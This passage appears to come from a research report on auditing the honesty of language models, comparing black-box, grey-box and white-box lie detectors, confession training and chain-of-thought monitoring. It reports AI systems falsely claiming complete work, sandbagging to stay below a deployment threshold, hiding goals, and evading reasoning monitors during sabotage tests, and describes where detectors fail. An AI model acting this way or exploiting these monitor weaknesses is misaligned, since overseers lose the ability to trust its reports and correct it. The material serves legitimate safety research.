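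She also cannot conclude that the model meant to mislead the manager. Even if it represented the number as false, it might have treated the report as a draft to fill in later. To establish intent, she would need evidence that it wrote "0" because it expected the manager to believe that figure.

Further tests can narrow the possibilities. The auditor could have the model list the failed tests by name in the same conversation, just before it writes the report. If it still writes "0", she can largely rule out that it overlooked the log. She could define a failure as any test marked "failed", which would rule out a different way of counting. She could also keep the manager impatient but have him ask for the exact number. If the zeros then disappeared, they would seem to depend on what the manager wanted to hear, as a lie would. However, a habit learned from readers' approval might produce the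 same pattern.

Even without any of these tests, a behaviour certificate could state that the model contradicted the log in seven of ten reports of this kind.

### Doubts about the reference answer

Pressure may change what a model believes, so a false statement made under pressure could still be honest. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that present new evidence and, where they could, choosing facts from years that the models' training data covers. After filtering for this and other faults, they kept about 65% of the examples they had collected. This removes the obvious cases, but a prompt may change a belief without offering any evidence, as the Qwen experiment suggests. Using a record reduces the problem because a model can see the log under both prompts, but the model could still decide under pressure that the three failures were faults in the tests.

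Role-play is harder to deal with. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter that introduced MASK, objected that the results might only show that more capable models are better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional settings. GPT-4o's self-reports also suggest that it could step out of its role and disown what it had said, but this doesn't rule out role-play, because an actor can do the same.

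The objection is strongest when the model writes text for someone else to use. In the unpublished part of MASK, 12.4% of examples involve requests for disinformation and 20.6% ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. If a user asks for a false press statement and gets one, the model may deceive the public, but it has made no claim to the user. Up to a third of a MASK score may therefore measure willingness to help other people lie, whereas the buyer of the supplier report wants to know whether the model lies to her. The closest match to her case is the 27% of examples in which the prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

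The neutral answer may itself be a lie, and asking three times doesn't help if the model lies consistently. This is less of a worry when the neutral answer is true and well known, because the model would be lying only if it believed a falsehood and happened to state the truth. An auditor can therefore put more trust in examples where the neutral answer is correct. In the 2025 study, these were usually over 70% of the examples for the stronger models. The auditor can't check the neutral answer this way when nobody knows the truth or when the question concerns the model's own goals. If she has a record to compare with the model's statements, she needs the neutral answer only as a sign that the model can read the record.

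Finally, developers might train on the public examples, deliberately or by accident, and so raise a model's score without making it more honest elsewhere. Comparing scores on the public and unpublished examples could reveal this, but the safeguard is imperfect because anyone who tests a closed model on the unpublished examples has to send them to the provider's computers. Record-based tests are easier to protect because an auditor can generate a new log with a different number of failures for every run, which makes memorised answers useless. A model could still learn to recognise this kind of test and behave well during it.

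### Misleading reports that contain no false claim

Suppose the three failures were all in the login tests, and the report to the manager reads, "All 60 payment tests passed, and performance improved by 12%." Both claims are true and the model believes them, but the report could easily mislead the manager into thinking the software is ready.

One of MASK's creators acknowledged in the discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* that it counts lies of omission as evasion, so a model that misleads by leaving things out scores better than one that states a falsehood.

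The file-review experiments show how much this can matter. Among runs in which the agent left files unread, Smyth and colleagues found very different patterns:

| Model | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

An auditor who counted only false claims would rate Grok 4.6 by far the most honest of the three models. If she also counted silence, Grok 4.6's rate of misleading reports would be 75.6%, and Claude Opus 5 would do best.

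Leaving out information is misleading only if the reader had reason to expect it. In this experiment, the prompts asked each agent to describe the scope of its review, so it is reasonable to count an unmentioned gap as misleading. In other cases, people may disagree about what a report should have included. Twenty volunteers checked 100 of the verdicts that Xu and colleagues had obtained from a language model and agreed with 97% of them. Most of the disagreements were about concealment, which the language model was more likely to find than the volunteers were.

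Judges also need to see the right evidence. Advani asked five language models to spot false claims of success from records of agents' work, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, while a simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The models tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. Smyth and colleagues avoided this weakness by having a program work out which files each agent had read and giving the judge that list.

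For the supplier report, a laboratory could agree with buyers in advance on the facts any fair report must include, such as the number of late deliveries, and count how many the model leaves out. To detect slant, it could compare how many favourable and unfavourable facts the model mentions with and without the hint that the client wants a clean report. If the hint cuts the unfavourable facts mentioned from eight of ten to two of ten, while the favourable ones stay the same, it has slanted the report even if every sentence is true. The laboratory could also ask people who haven't seen the records to read each report and say how many deliveries were late. If most of them answer "none" when some were late, the report has misled them, whatever the model believed.

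## Asking the model about its honesty and reading its reasoning

An auditor who doubts a model's statement can question the model using only an API. She can't assume the replies are true, but a model that has just lied may answer differently from one that hasn't, even when the questions are unrelated to the lie.

### Unrelated follow-up questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector on this idea in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions and asked the same ones whatever the suspected lie was about. Twenty-four are about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no right answer, and one of them asks the model to pick yes or no at random.

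After a suspect statement, the researchers ask one question, record the answer, and return the conversation to the point just after the statement before asking the next question, so that the answers don't influence each other. Logistic regression then turns the 48 answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. The researchers trained the regression on 70% of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers that they had prompted GPT-3.5 to produce.

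A question about Venezuela can expose a lie about deliveries, probably because language models tend to continue a conversation the way it began, so a model that has lied once is more likely to lie again. The detector's score closely tracked how often the model lied in later answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. The detector raised false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when a later prompt told the model to be truthful from then on. It therefore seems to detect a disposition to keep lying rather than the lie itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't know why the questions without right answers work.

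One of their checks bears directly on the difference between the flatterer and the misreader. When they replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated the conversation as unlikely to contain a lie, so it was not just detecting false statements. However, the honest model hadn't made those mistakes itself, so the check doesn't quite match the misreader's case.

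In 2023, the method worked well on lies like those in the training data. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new subjects and 0.98 when the model lied about only one topic. It fell to 0.76 when the model played characters with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson hiding a product's faults, and to 0.42 when the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, as the flatterer does. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and, as Cooney and colleagues note, the method often scored near chance in later tests that included models trained to lie.

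The method requires returning to an earlier point in a conversation, which an API customer can do by resending the conversation with a different final question. It works better with token probabilities, because a lie may shift the probability of "yes" without changing the answer. For the role-playing lies, adding probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 with the questions about lying, and from 0.62 to 0.81 with the questions that have no right answer. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest estimating them by asking each question repeatedly, but they didn't test this. At $40 per million output tokens and 2,000 tokens an answer, asking 48 questions would cost $3.84 for each statement checked, or $38.40 if each question were asked ten times.

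### Asking the model directly

GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", and it stood by its lies in more than 80% of its answers to follow-up questions. Some newer models admit to lying far more often. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's research blog. In most settings, they identified lies with a method similar to MASK's. GPT-5 reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them, so even the final labels are uncertain.

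With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording, and smaller models were close to chance. All the models did better when shown a transcript and asked whether the AI in it had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when questioned, and that quoting the conversation takes it out of the role.

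Quoting the conversation also changes what the test measures. Suppose the auditor opens a new conversation, supplies the delivery records and the report, and asks whether the report contains anything false. If the model now counts three late deliveries, it will flag the sentence. That would catch the flatterer, but also a misreader that happened to read the dates correctly the second time. The model's verdict is in effect another neutral answer and, like MASK's, shows only how the model answers in that setting. A model that recognised the report as its own could also call it accurate to protect it.

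### Training a model to report its lies

Hopkins and colleagues hoped that training would make self-reports more reliable. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 transcripts per experiment, teaching each model to answer A if it had lied and B if it hadn't. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. On the familiar types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the new ones it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning, and more training didn't close the gap between familiar and new types.

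If a detector's scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 9% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half. A certificate should quote the lower figure because nobody can list in advance the kinds of lie a closed model might tell.

How well a detector trained on one type of lie worked on another depended mostly on how similar the two looked. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, since both involved pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The detectors had probably learned the typical wording of each setting. Some of the training labels may also have been wrong. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the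 labels in one setting, which tested whether models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own.

An outside auditor couldn't train GPT-6 Astra this way because OpenAI doesn't allow it to be fine-tuned. But she loses little, because larger models given only a prompt often beat the fine-tuned detectors.

### Making dishonest models more honest

An auditor could also try to make the model honest and then ask the honest version about the original's statements. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They used two settings with an ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three with Claude models that they or earlier researchers had trained to conceal something:

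| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | States falsehoods when its role encourages them | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful intent | Gives wrong answers when the user seems to plan harm | Answers the neutral version correctly |
| Password | Solves mathematics problems poorly without a password | Solves them well with it |
| Secret instruction | Follows an encrypted instruction but denies that it exists | Obeys the instruction |
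| Hidden goal | Exploits flaws in automated graders but denies doing so | Has revealed the goal under other prompts |

The researchers didn't let any technique use examples from these settings. This makes the comparison relevant to certification, since an auditor wouldn't have confirmed lies from the closed model either.

The models were honest 27% of the time at first. Fine-tuning them on unrelated examples of honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The hidden goal was the hardest thing to get the models to reveal. Prompts produced honest answers in only 10% of cases and fine-tuning in 36%. Four attempts with a prompt did about as well as one attempt with the best method. An auditor could make four attempts through an API but would then need a way to tell which answer was honest.

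To detect lies, Wang and colleagues quoted each model's answer back to it and asked whether the answer contained falsehoods. This gave a mean AUROC of 0.82, and using the honesty-trained version as the judge raised it to 0.88. Methods that read or altered the models' activations did worse. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, gave an AUROC of only 0.54.

One encouraging self-classification result is that training the models to conceal something didn't teach them to defend the concealment when someone quoted their statements in a new conversation. But Wang and colleagues say they made little effort to build models that lie consistently across contexts, and those are the models a certificate would most need to rule out.

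Wang and colleagues' detectors also flagged about 5% of answers to ordinary questions. Some of these answers contained mistakes, which the researchers count as lies if the model can identify them. They think 5% may be close to the true rate, which would be fifty times the supplier certificate's limit of one in a thousand. In a sample of 3,000 statements, a laboratory would have to investigate about 150 flags and decide which were lies and which were mistakes the model could identify only on rereading.

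### Models trained to censor

Models that researchers train to lie may be easier to catch than models that became dishonest in commercial training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied open models whose Chinese developers trained them to avoid topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer questions about these topics or answer falsely, but they sometimes give the correct facts, so they evidently have the information.

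The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3 32B tended to answer falsely and used GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, to help compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The researchers call this an honesty score, but under the definitions used here it measures truthfulness.

One of the best techniques needs only ordinary prompts. It places 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to 77 and cut the share of its answers that contradicted a known fact from 38% to 13%. Qwen3.5's score rose from 27 to 51. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the models must already have had the information.

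But the technique may not work by making models more honest. Filling the prompt with random conversations also helped the Qwen3 models a good deal, perhaps because censorship training has less effect later in a long conversation. An auditor who gets a better answer this way learns that the model can do better than its usual answer, but not what it believed when it gave that answer, which customers will still get.

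Self-classification also worked fairly well on the censored models. When Casademunt and colleagues presented a model's answer as if another model had written it, balanced accuracy was 86% on Qwen3 32B and 83% on a smaller Qwen3 model. The uncensored GPT-4.1 mini reached 92% and 96% on the same answers. These figures exclude partly correct answers, so an auditor should expect lower accuracy on a realistic mix of answers.

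Asking for a confession in the same conversation was less reliable. Balanced accuracy fell to 75% for the larger model and to 34% for the smaller one, well below the 50% expected by chance. The smaller model confessed to inaccuracy or bias for 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones.

The table shows which of these techniques a customer could use, with results from the two studies:

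| Technique | Result | Available to a GPT-6 Astra customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting an answer back and asking if it is false | AUROC 0.82 on the Claude models; balanced accuracy 83–86% on Qwen3 | Yes |
| Putting honest examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15 to 77 | Yes |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the usual conversation format | DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15 to 83 | Only if the API accepts such text |
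| Fine-tuning on honest answers | Honesty on the Claude models rose from 27% to 52% | No |
| Probes | Balanced accuracy 71–83% on Qwen3 | No |

The techniques available to customers are therefore among the best, which helps outside auditors. These techniques might still miss a model that lies more consistently than the ones in these studies.

### Confessions

A developer can try to train a model to report honestly on its own answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only on its honesty. Admitting a violation never lowers the reward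 for the main answer, so the model can cheat on the task, keep that reward, and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

The model might learn to deceive the confession judge too, because the judge doesn't know whether the model followed its instructions and can reward only an account it finds convincing. Friedl and colleagues' theorem is a reason to worry about this kind of training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to be convincing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling its tests, so cheating earns more reward. When the model is then asked to confess, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but an admission that shows exactly how it cheated could convince the judge more often.

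OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their actual length, and the judge often accepted these labels. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training and eventually reported nearly all of its violations.

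OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in one case in ten. OpenAI adds that nearly all the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Such confessions would be false but honest, although that explanation depends on OpenAI's reading of each case.

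Barak and colleagues found one apparent setback in a later version. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the prompt stated that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below the limit. An auditor could conclude from such an admission that the answers were lies, but would not learn the motive, which matters most for understanding the model's goals.

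The argument that honesty is the easiest option is also weaker when the model has no evidence to point to. A model that gave a flattering answer could support its confession by listing the three late deliveries it left out. If a model secretly had a goal of its own, the conversation might contain nothing for the judge to check, and a denial could be as convincing as an admission. Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

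Only the developer can add this training. A customer can ask any model for a similar report, but before the training, OpenAI's model was more likely to say only that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. If a provider offered confessions through its API, an auditor could test them with tasks whose outcomes she can check, such as the log with three failed tests, and count how often the model admits that it reported falsely.

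### Whether a self-report comes from the process it describes

A model can report its own behaviour accurately without any access to how it made its choices. For example, it might correctly say that it prefers cheap suppliers after inferring this from what most buyers prefer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore call a self-report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produced that behaviour. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

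They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as choosing washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random hidden weights p₁ to p₅ for five features, such as price and noise, and the right choice was the option x with the higher value of

U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values of feature i. The training showed the models which choices were right but never stated the weights. The researchers then estimated each model's weights from its choices, asked it in separate conversations what its weights were, and measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines couldn't supply the answer.

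Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices matched the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later the correlation rose slightly, to 0.92, and faithfulness rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its weights. Two smaller models chose just as well but ended up with negative faithfulness. A model can therefore be very good at a task and wrong about how it does it, and its report would still be honest if it believed what it said.

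To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to reporting on them. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in 32 faithful models and 0.08 in 32 unfaithful ones. The two tasks relied most on the same layer of the network in the faithful models and on layers 11 apart in the unfaithful ones.

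The groups differ clearly, but individual models are harder to tell apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Some faithful models had low scores, possibly because they produced correct reports through a separate mechanism. The experiment also covered only simple preferences that the researchers had trained into the models.

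An API customer can measure faithfulness but not grounding. She could ask GPT-6 Astra to choose between many pairs of invented suppliers, estimate how much price and punctuality influence its choices, and compare the estimate with the model's own description of how it chooses. If the two agreed, she might trust its descriptions of similar choices. For a claim she couldn't check against behaviour, such as a denial of hidden goals, she would want evidence that the claim was grounded, and getting that evidence requires access to the model's weights.

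### Reading the chain of thought

A model's reasoning can show what it thought before it answered. OpenAI published part of the reasoning from the word-count experiment, in which the model wrote that its counts "may not be exact". The model then put exact numbers after its sentences. Together, the reasoning and the answer are good evidence that the model asserted counts it wasn't sure of, which the answer alone wouldn't have shown.

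In the available measurements, however, reading the reasoning as well as the answer helped little. When Wang and colleagues gave a judge model the reasoning along with the answer, its AUROC rose from 0.95 to 0.96 on MASK, from 0.80 to 0.84 on the secret instruction, and from 0.64 to 0.66 on the password-locked model. Reasoning also didn't make models more truthful in the censorship study. Qwen3 32B scored 43 without reasoning and 42 with it, and the smaller model scored 17 without it and 14 with it.

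One reason may be that models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Hopkins and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice examples in which a star always marked the correct option, then asked a question with the star beside a wrong one. When a model chose the starred option and was asked for its reasoning, it typically defended the choice on the merits without mentioning the star. In one case, a model chose a graph as the best way to record data about fish and explained why a graph suited quantitative measurements. Among the Gemma models, this behaviour became more common with size, rising from 51% to 78%.

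Hopkins and colleagues call these explanations lies, but also suggest that the model may not know the star affected it. It would then be like a person who sincerely gives a plausible reason for a choice made on impulse. The models wrote these explanations after answering, so the result doesn't show how often reasoning written before an answer leaves out the answer's real causes. There is more reason to expect that earlier reasoning to reflect the computation, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor did better with the chain of thought than with a confession in many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer.

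Reasoning that contains an admission, such as "three deliveries were late, but the client wants a clean report", is much more useful as evidence of what a model believes than reasoning without one, because a model can lie without writing down its plan.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier report contains a lie, and that a lying model admits it in its reasoning 80% of the time, while an honest model never appears to. If the auditor reads the reasoning and finds no admission, the chance of a lie falls to 2.2%. If she reads a summary instead, and summaries leave out half of the admissions, the chance falls only to 6.3%.

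She can't do this calculation for OpenAI's closed models, because she doesn't know how often the summaries leave out admissions. She also loses the exact wording, the answers the model considered and rejected, and any remark about what the client wants to hear. An accurate summary may still describe how the model analysed the records and omit the one sentence in which it decided to ignore them. OpenAI could measure the loss by running the same monitor on the raw reasoning and on the summaries, and could publish both results.

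Raw reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and OpenAI's internal monitors sometimes failed to catch it during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

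Most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, so they don't show that it conceals its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a model can leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, their absence is weaker evidence of honesty, even for someone who reads all of the reasoning. In the example above, if the share of lies with a written admission fell from 80% to 40%, a reader of the full text would be no better off than the reader of the summary.

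OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought. Six days after the release, it added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh that result against the limits of the monitoring.

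## Detectors compared with and without internal access

OpenAI withholds GPT-6 Astra's activations, token probabilities and raw reasoning, so an auditor needs to know how much worse lie detection is without them. The fairest test is to run detectors with different levels of access on the same lies, which researchers can do on open models. Several groups have done this or something close to it, but their results conflict, mostly because they tested different kinds of lie, labelled them in different ways, and used judge models of different strength.

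### Lies told on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, and kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up its lie if challenged.

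They then trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. One type praises the work of anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third deliberately gets math questions wrong in English but not in other languages. The organisms deny these habits when asked. For comparison, the researchers asked similar questions about habits the organisms didn't have, so that denying them was honest.

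| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Balanced accuracy, models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe (the "Apollo" probe) | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
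| Judge model (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Reasoning and answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The figures are medians, except for the judge's first entry, which gives its scores on the two Qwen models behind the organisms. A customer couldn't run any of these detectors on GPT-6 Astra in the form Cooney and colleagues used, because the first two need activations, the third needs token probabilities, and the judge needs the raw reasoning.

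At a false-positive rate of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching about 5% of lies, compared with about 71% at 0.85. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, but hardly any of their lies scored above the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary answers.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused these failures by giving an ordinary Qwen model one of the secrets, about the user's gender, in a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its low score on the trained version. This is a problem for certification, because an auditor who tested that probe only on prompted lies would greatly overestimate how well it works on a model that learned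 to lie in training.

The judge's lead is partly an artefact of how the replies were selected. Before testing the detectors, the researchers kept only replies whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. A model that lied without writing down its belief would have been much harder for the judge to catch.

The judge's task is harder when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, because the judge has only the answers to read. On four such models, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, the judge's balanced accuracy on prompted lies was between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo probe, which uses internal access, scored between 0.74 and 0.84. This comparison is the closest to an API customer's position, and the probe did clearly better. The judge's threshold may exaggerate the gap, however. An answer counted as a lie only if the judge rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10,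 which is a high bar when a wrong answer to a trivia question could easily be a mistake.

Better probes may narrow the judge's lead on trained lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Across the seven types of organism that Cooney and colleagues created, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer probe was tested only on organisms built from the more recent Qwen model, and only on lies that a monitor had already flagged from the reasoning. It also read the activations with the reasoning in place, so it may share some of the judge's advantage.

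### A competition between detectors

The organisers of a 2026 competition set out to measure how much weights and activations contribute to lie detection "beyond black-box tools alone", according to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for teams to create collections of lies. The competition's page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), says that nine independent teams prepared the data and that the organisers would rank detectors by their average AUROC on hidden test sets.

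Nineteen teams entered detectors in July. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model, and use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect's activations and token probabilities. The suspects had between 27 billion and 120 billion parameters, and some had extra training that changed how they lied.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both tracks for most of the month. Its black-box detector runs the judge four times:

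1. The judge answers the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect's final reply.
2. It rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims, leaving out hedging and any character the suspect is playing.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, using its own knowledge. One confident false claim is enough to make a reply deceptive.
4. It makes the same decision with the two options in the opposite order, which corrects for any preference for the first option.

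The table shows average AUROCs on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe, white-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Internal access therefore added only 0.019 to EleutherAI's overall score, and much of that probably didn't come from activations. The white-box version also showed the suspect its own conversation, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Under the definitions used here, this needs only grey-box access. The detector used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim it could check. On one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the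 white-box version did slightly worse than the black-box one.

SAIN, a team from Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. The gap between the tracks was again about 0.02.

These are all validation scores. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers announced the final placements, which depended on the hidden test sets. The scores may be too high, because a detector tuned for weeks against a leaderboard often does worse on new data.

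The competition may also have underestimated white-box detectors. The organisers created the lying versions of Qwen 3.5 with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an ordinary model. According to Al Zami and colleagues, who tested their own detectors on the hidden sets, a correction to the starter kit on 22 July left it unclear whether the adapters were applied when the official white-box readings were taken. If they weren't, the detectors were analysing activations from a model that nobody had trained to lie.

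But the black-box detectors probably did so well mainly because the lies were easy to check. In the development examples that the organisers gave teams, one model says Fiji is a brand of bottled water and another says Somalia is a delicious type of pasta. EleutherAI acknowledges that it is reasonable to wonder how far its method is really lie detection. When the suspect almost certainly knows the facts, a detector of false statements will also detect lies. But in the supplier example, it would flag the misreader as readily as the flatterer.

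### When every reply is the same

EleutherAI found that a judge can sometimes detect a lie even when the wording of the reply gives no clue. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 questions that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Since the wording never varies, a judge that reads only the reply should do no better than chance.

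Three judge models distinguished Gemma's false denials of knowledge from its true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have estimated whether Gemma could answer a question from whether they could. When the researchers removed Gemma's reply and tested whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question, its success predicted Gemma's with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions the judge could answer equally well, it could no longer reliably tell the false denials from the true ones.

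Language models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to have the same knowledge. In EleutherAI's data, when one of the two models lacked the answer to a question, the other lacked it too about 96% of the time, compared with a base rate of about 23%. The judge therefore has some reason to doubt a model that claims not to know something widely known, but this evidence comes from the question and doesn't show the model's internal state when it answered.

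The method fails when the suspect knows more than the judge. Suppose a suspect can answer 90 of 100 questions, a judge can answer 60 of those 90, and the suspect says "I don't know" to all 100. If the judge calls a denial a lie whenever the judge knows the answer, it will catch 60 lies and miss 30. Of the 40 denials it accepts, 30 will be lies. Its acceptance would therefore mislead buyers on the hardest questions, where they most need help.

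An auditor of a frontier model will often lack a stronger judge, since few models know more than the one she is auditing. A stronger judge helps when one is available. In the competition's first week, another team reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 using a stronger judge than the rules allowed, while EleutherAI was at 0.71. Similarly, Hopkins and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models with a simple prompt often beat smaller ones fine-tuned to detect lies. An auditor could use the audited model itself as the judge, but she would then have to trust it. EleutherAI found that this worked well for Qwen 3.5 27B but not for the Gemma or Nemotron models.

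The supplier report is an easier case because the buyer can give the judge the same delivery records. No such records exist for a model's own goals. When EleutherAI tested denials about the suspect itself, with no outside fact to check them against, the judges performed at chance.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses this weakness to argue for internal access. A judge has to be capable enough to supervise the suspect, and it can't reach knowledge the suspect doesn't reveal. A white-box detector uses the suspect's own representations, so in principle it improves as the suspect does. Cooney and colleagues found some support for this, since their probes detected instructed lies better in more capable models. Dingeto's internal reading also kept working when Gemma concealed answers confidently, while the detector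 that used output probabilities got much worse. Neither result covers a frontier model whose knowledge exceeds that of every available judge.

### Probes that reverse

EleutherAI trained more than ten probes for the competition and repeatedly saw good results in development fall to chance on the leaderboard. The researchers then ran five of the probes on a wide range of deception data, including secret-keeping, deliberate underperformance and misleading reports by agents. Each probe did very well on some of this data but scored significantly below chance on other data, where it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

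The role-play experiments by von Klinski and colleagues show that a probe's signal can reverse. Like the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the Did-You-Lie probe did well on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer followed its own prompt (AUROC 0.901). Its AUROC fell to 0.328 when true and false answers both followed the prompt to play a character.

In a normal conversation, a false answer is less likely than a true one and breaks the model's usual rules. In role-play, the false answer is more likely and follows instructions better. A probe that has learned to associate lying with unlikely or disobedient text will therefore label false role-play answers as honest and true ones as lies.

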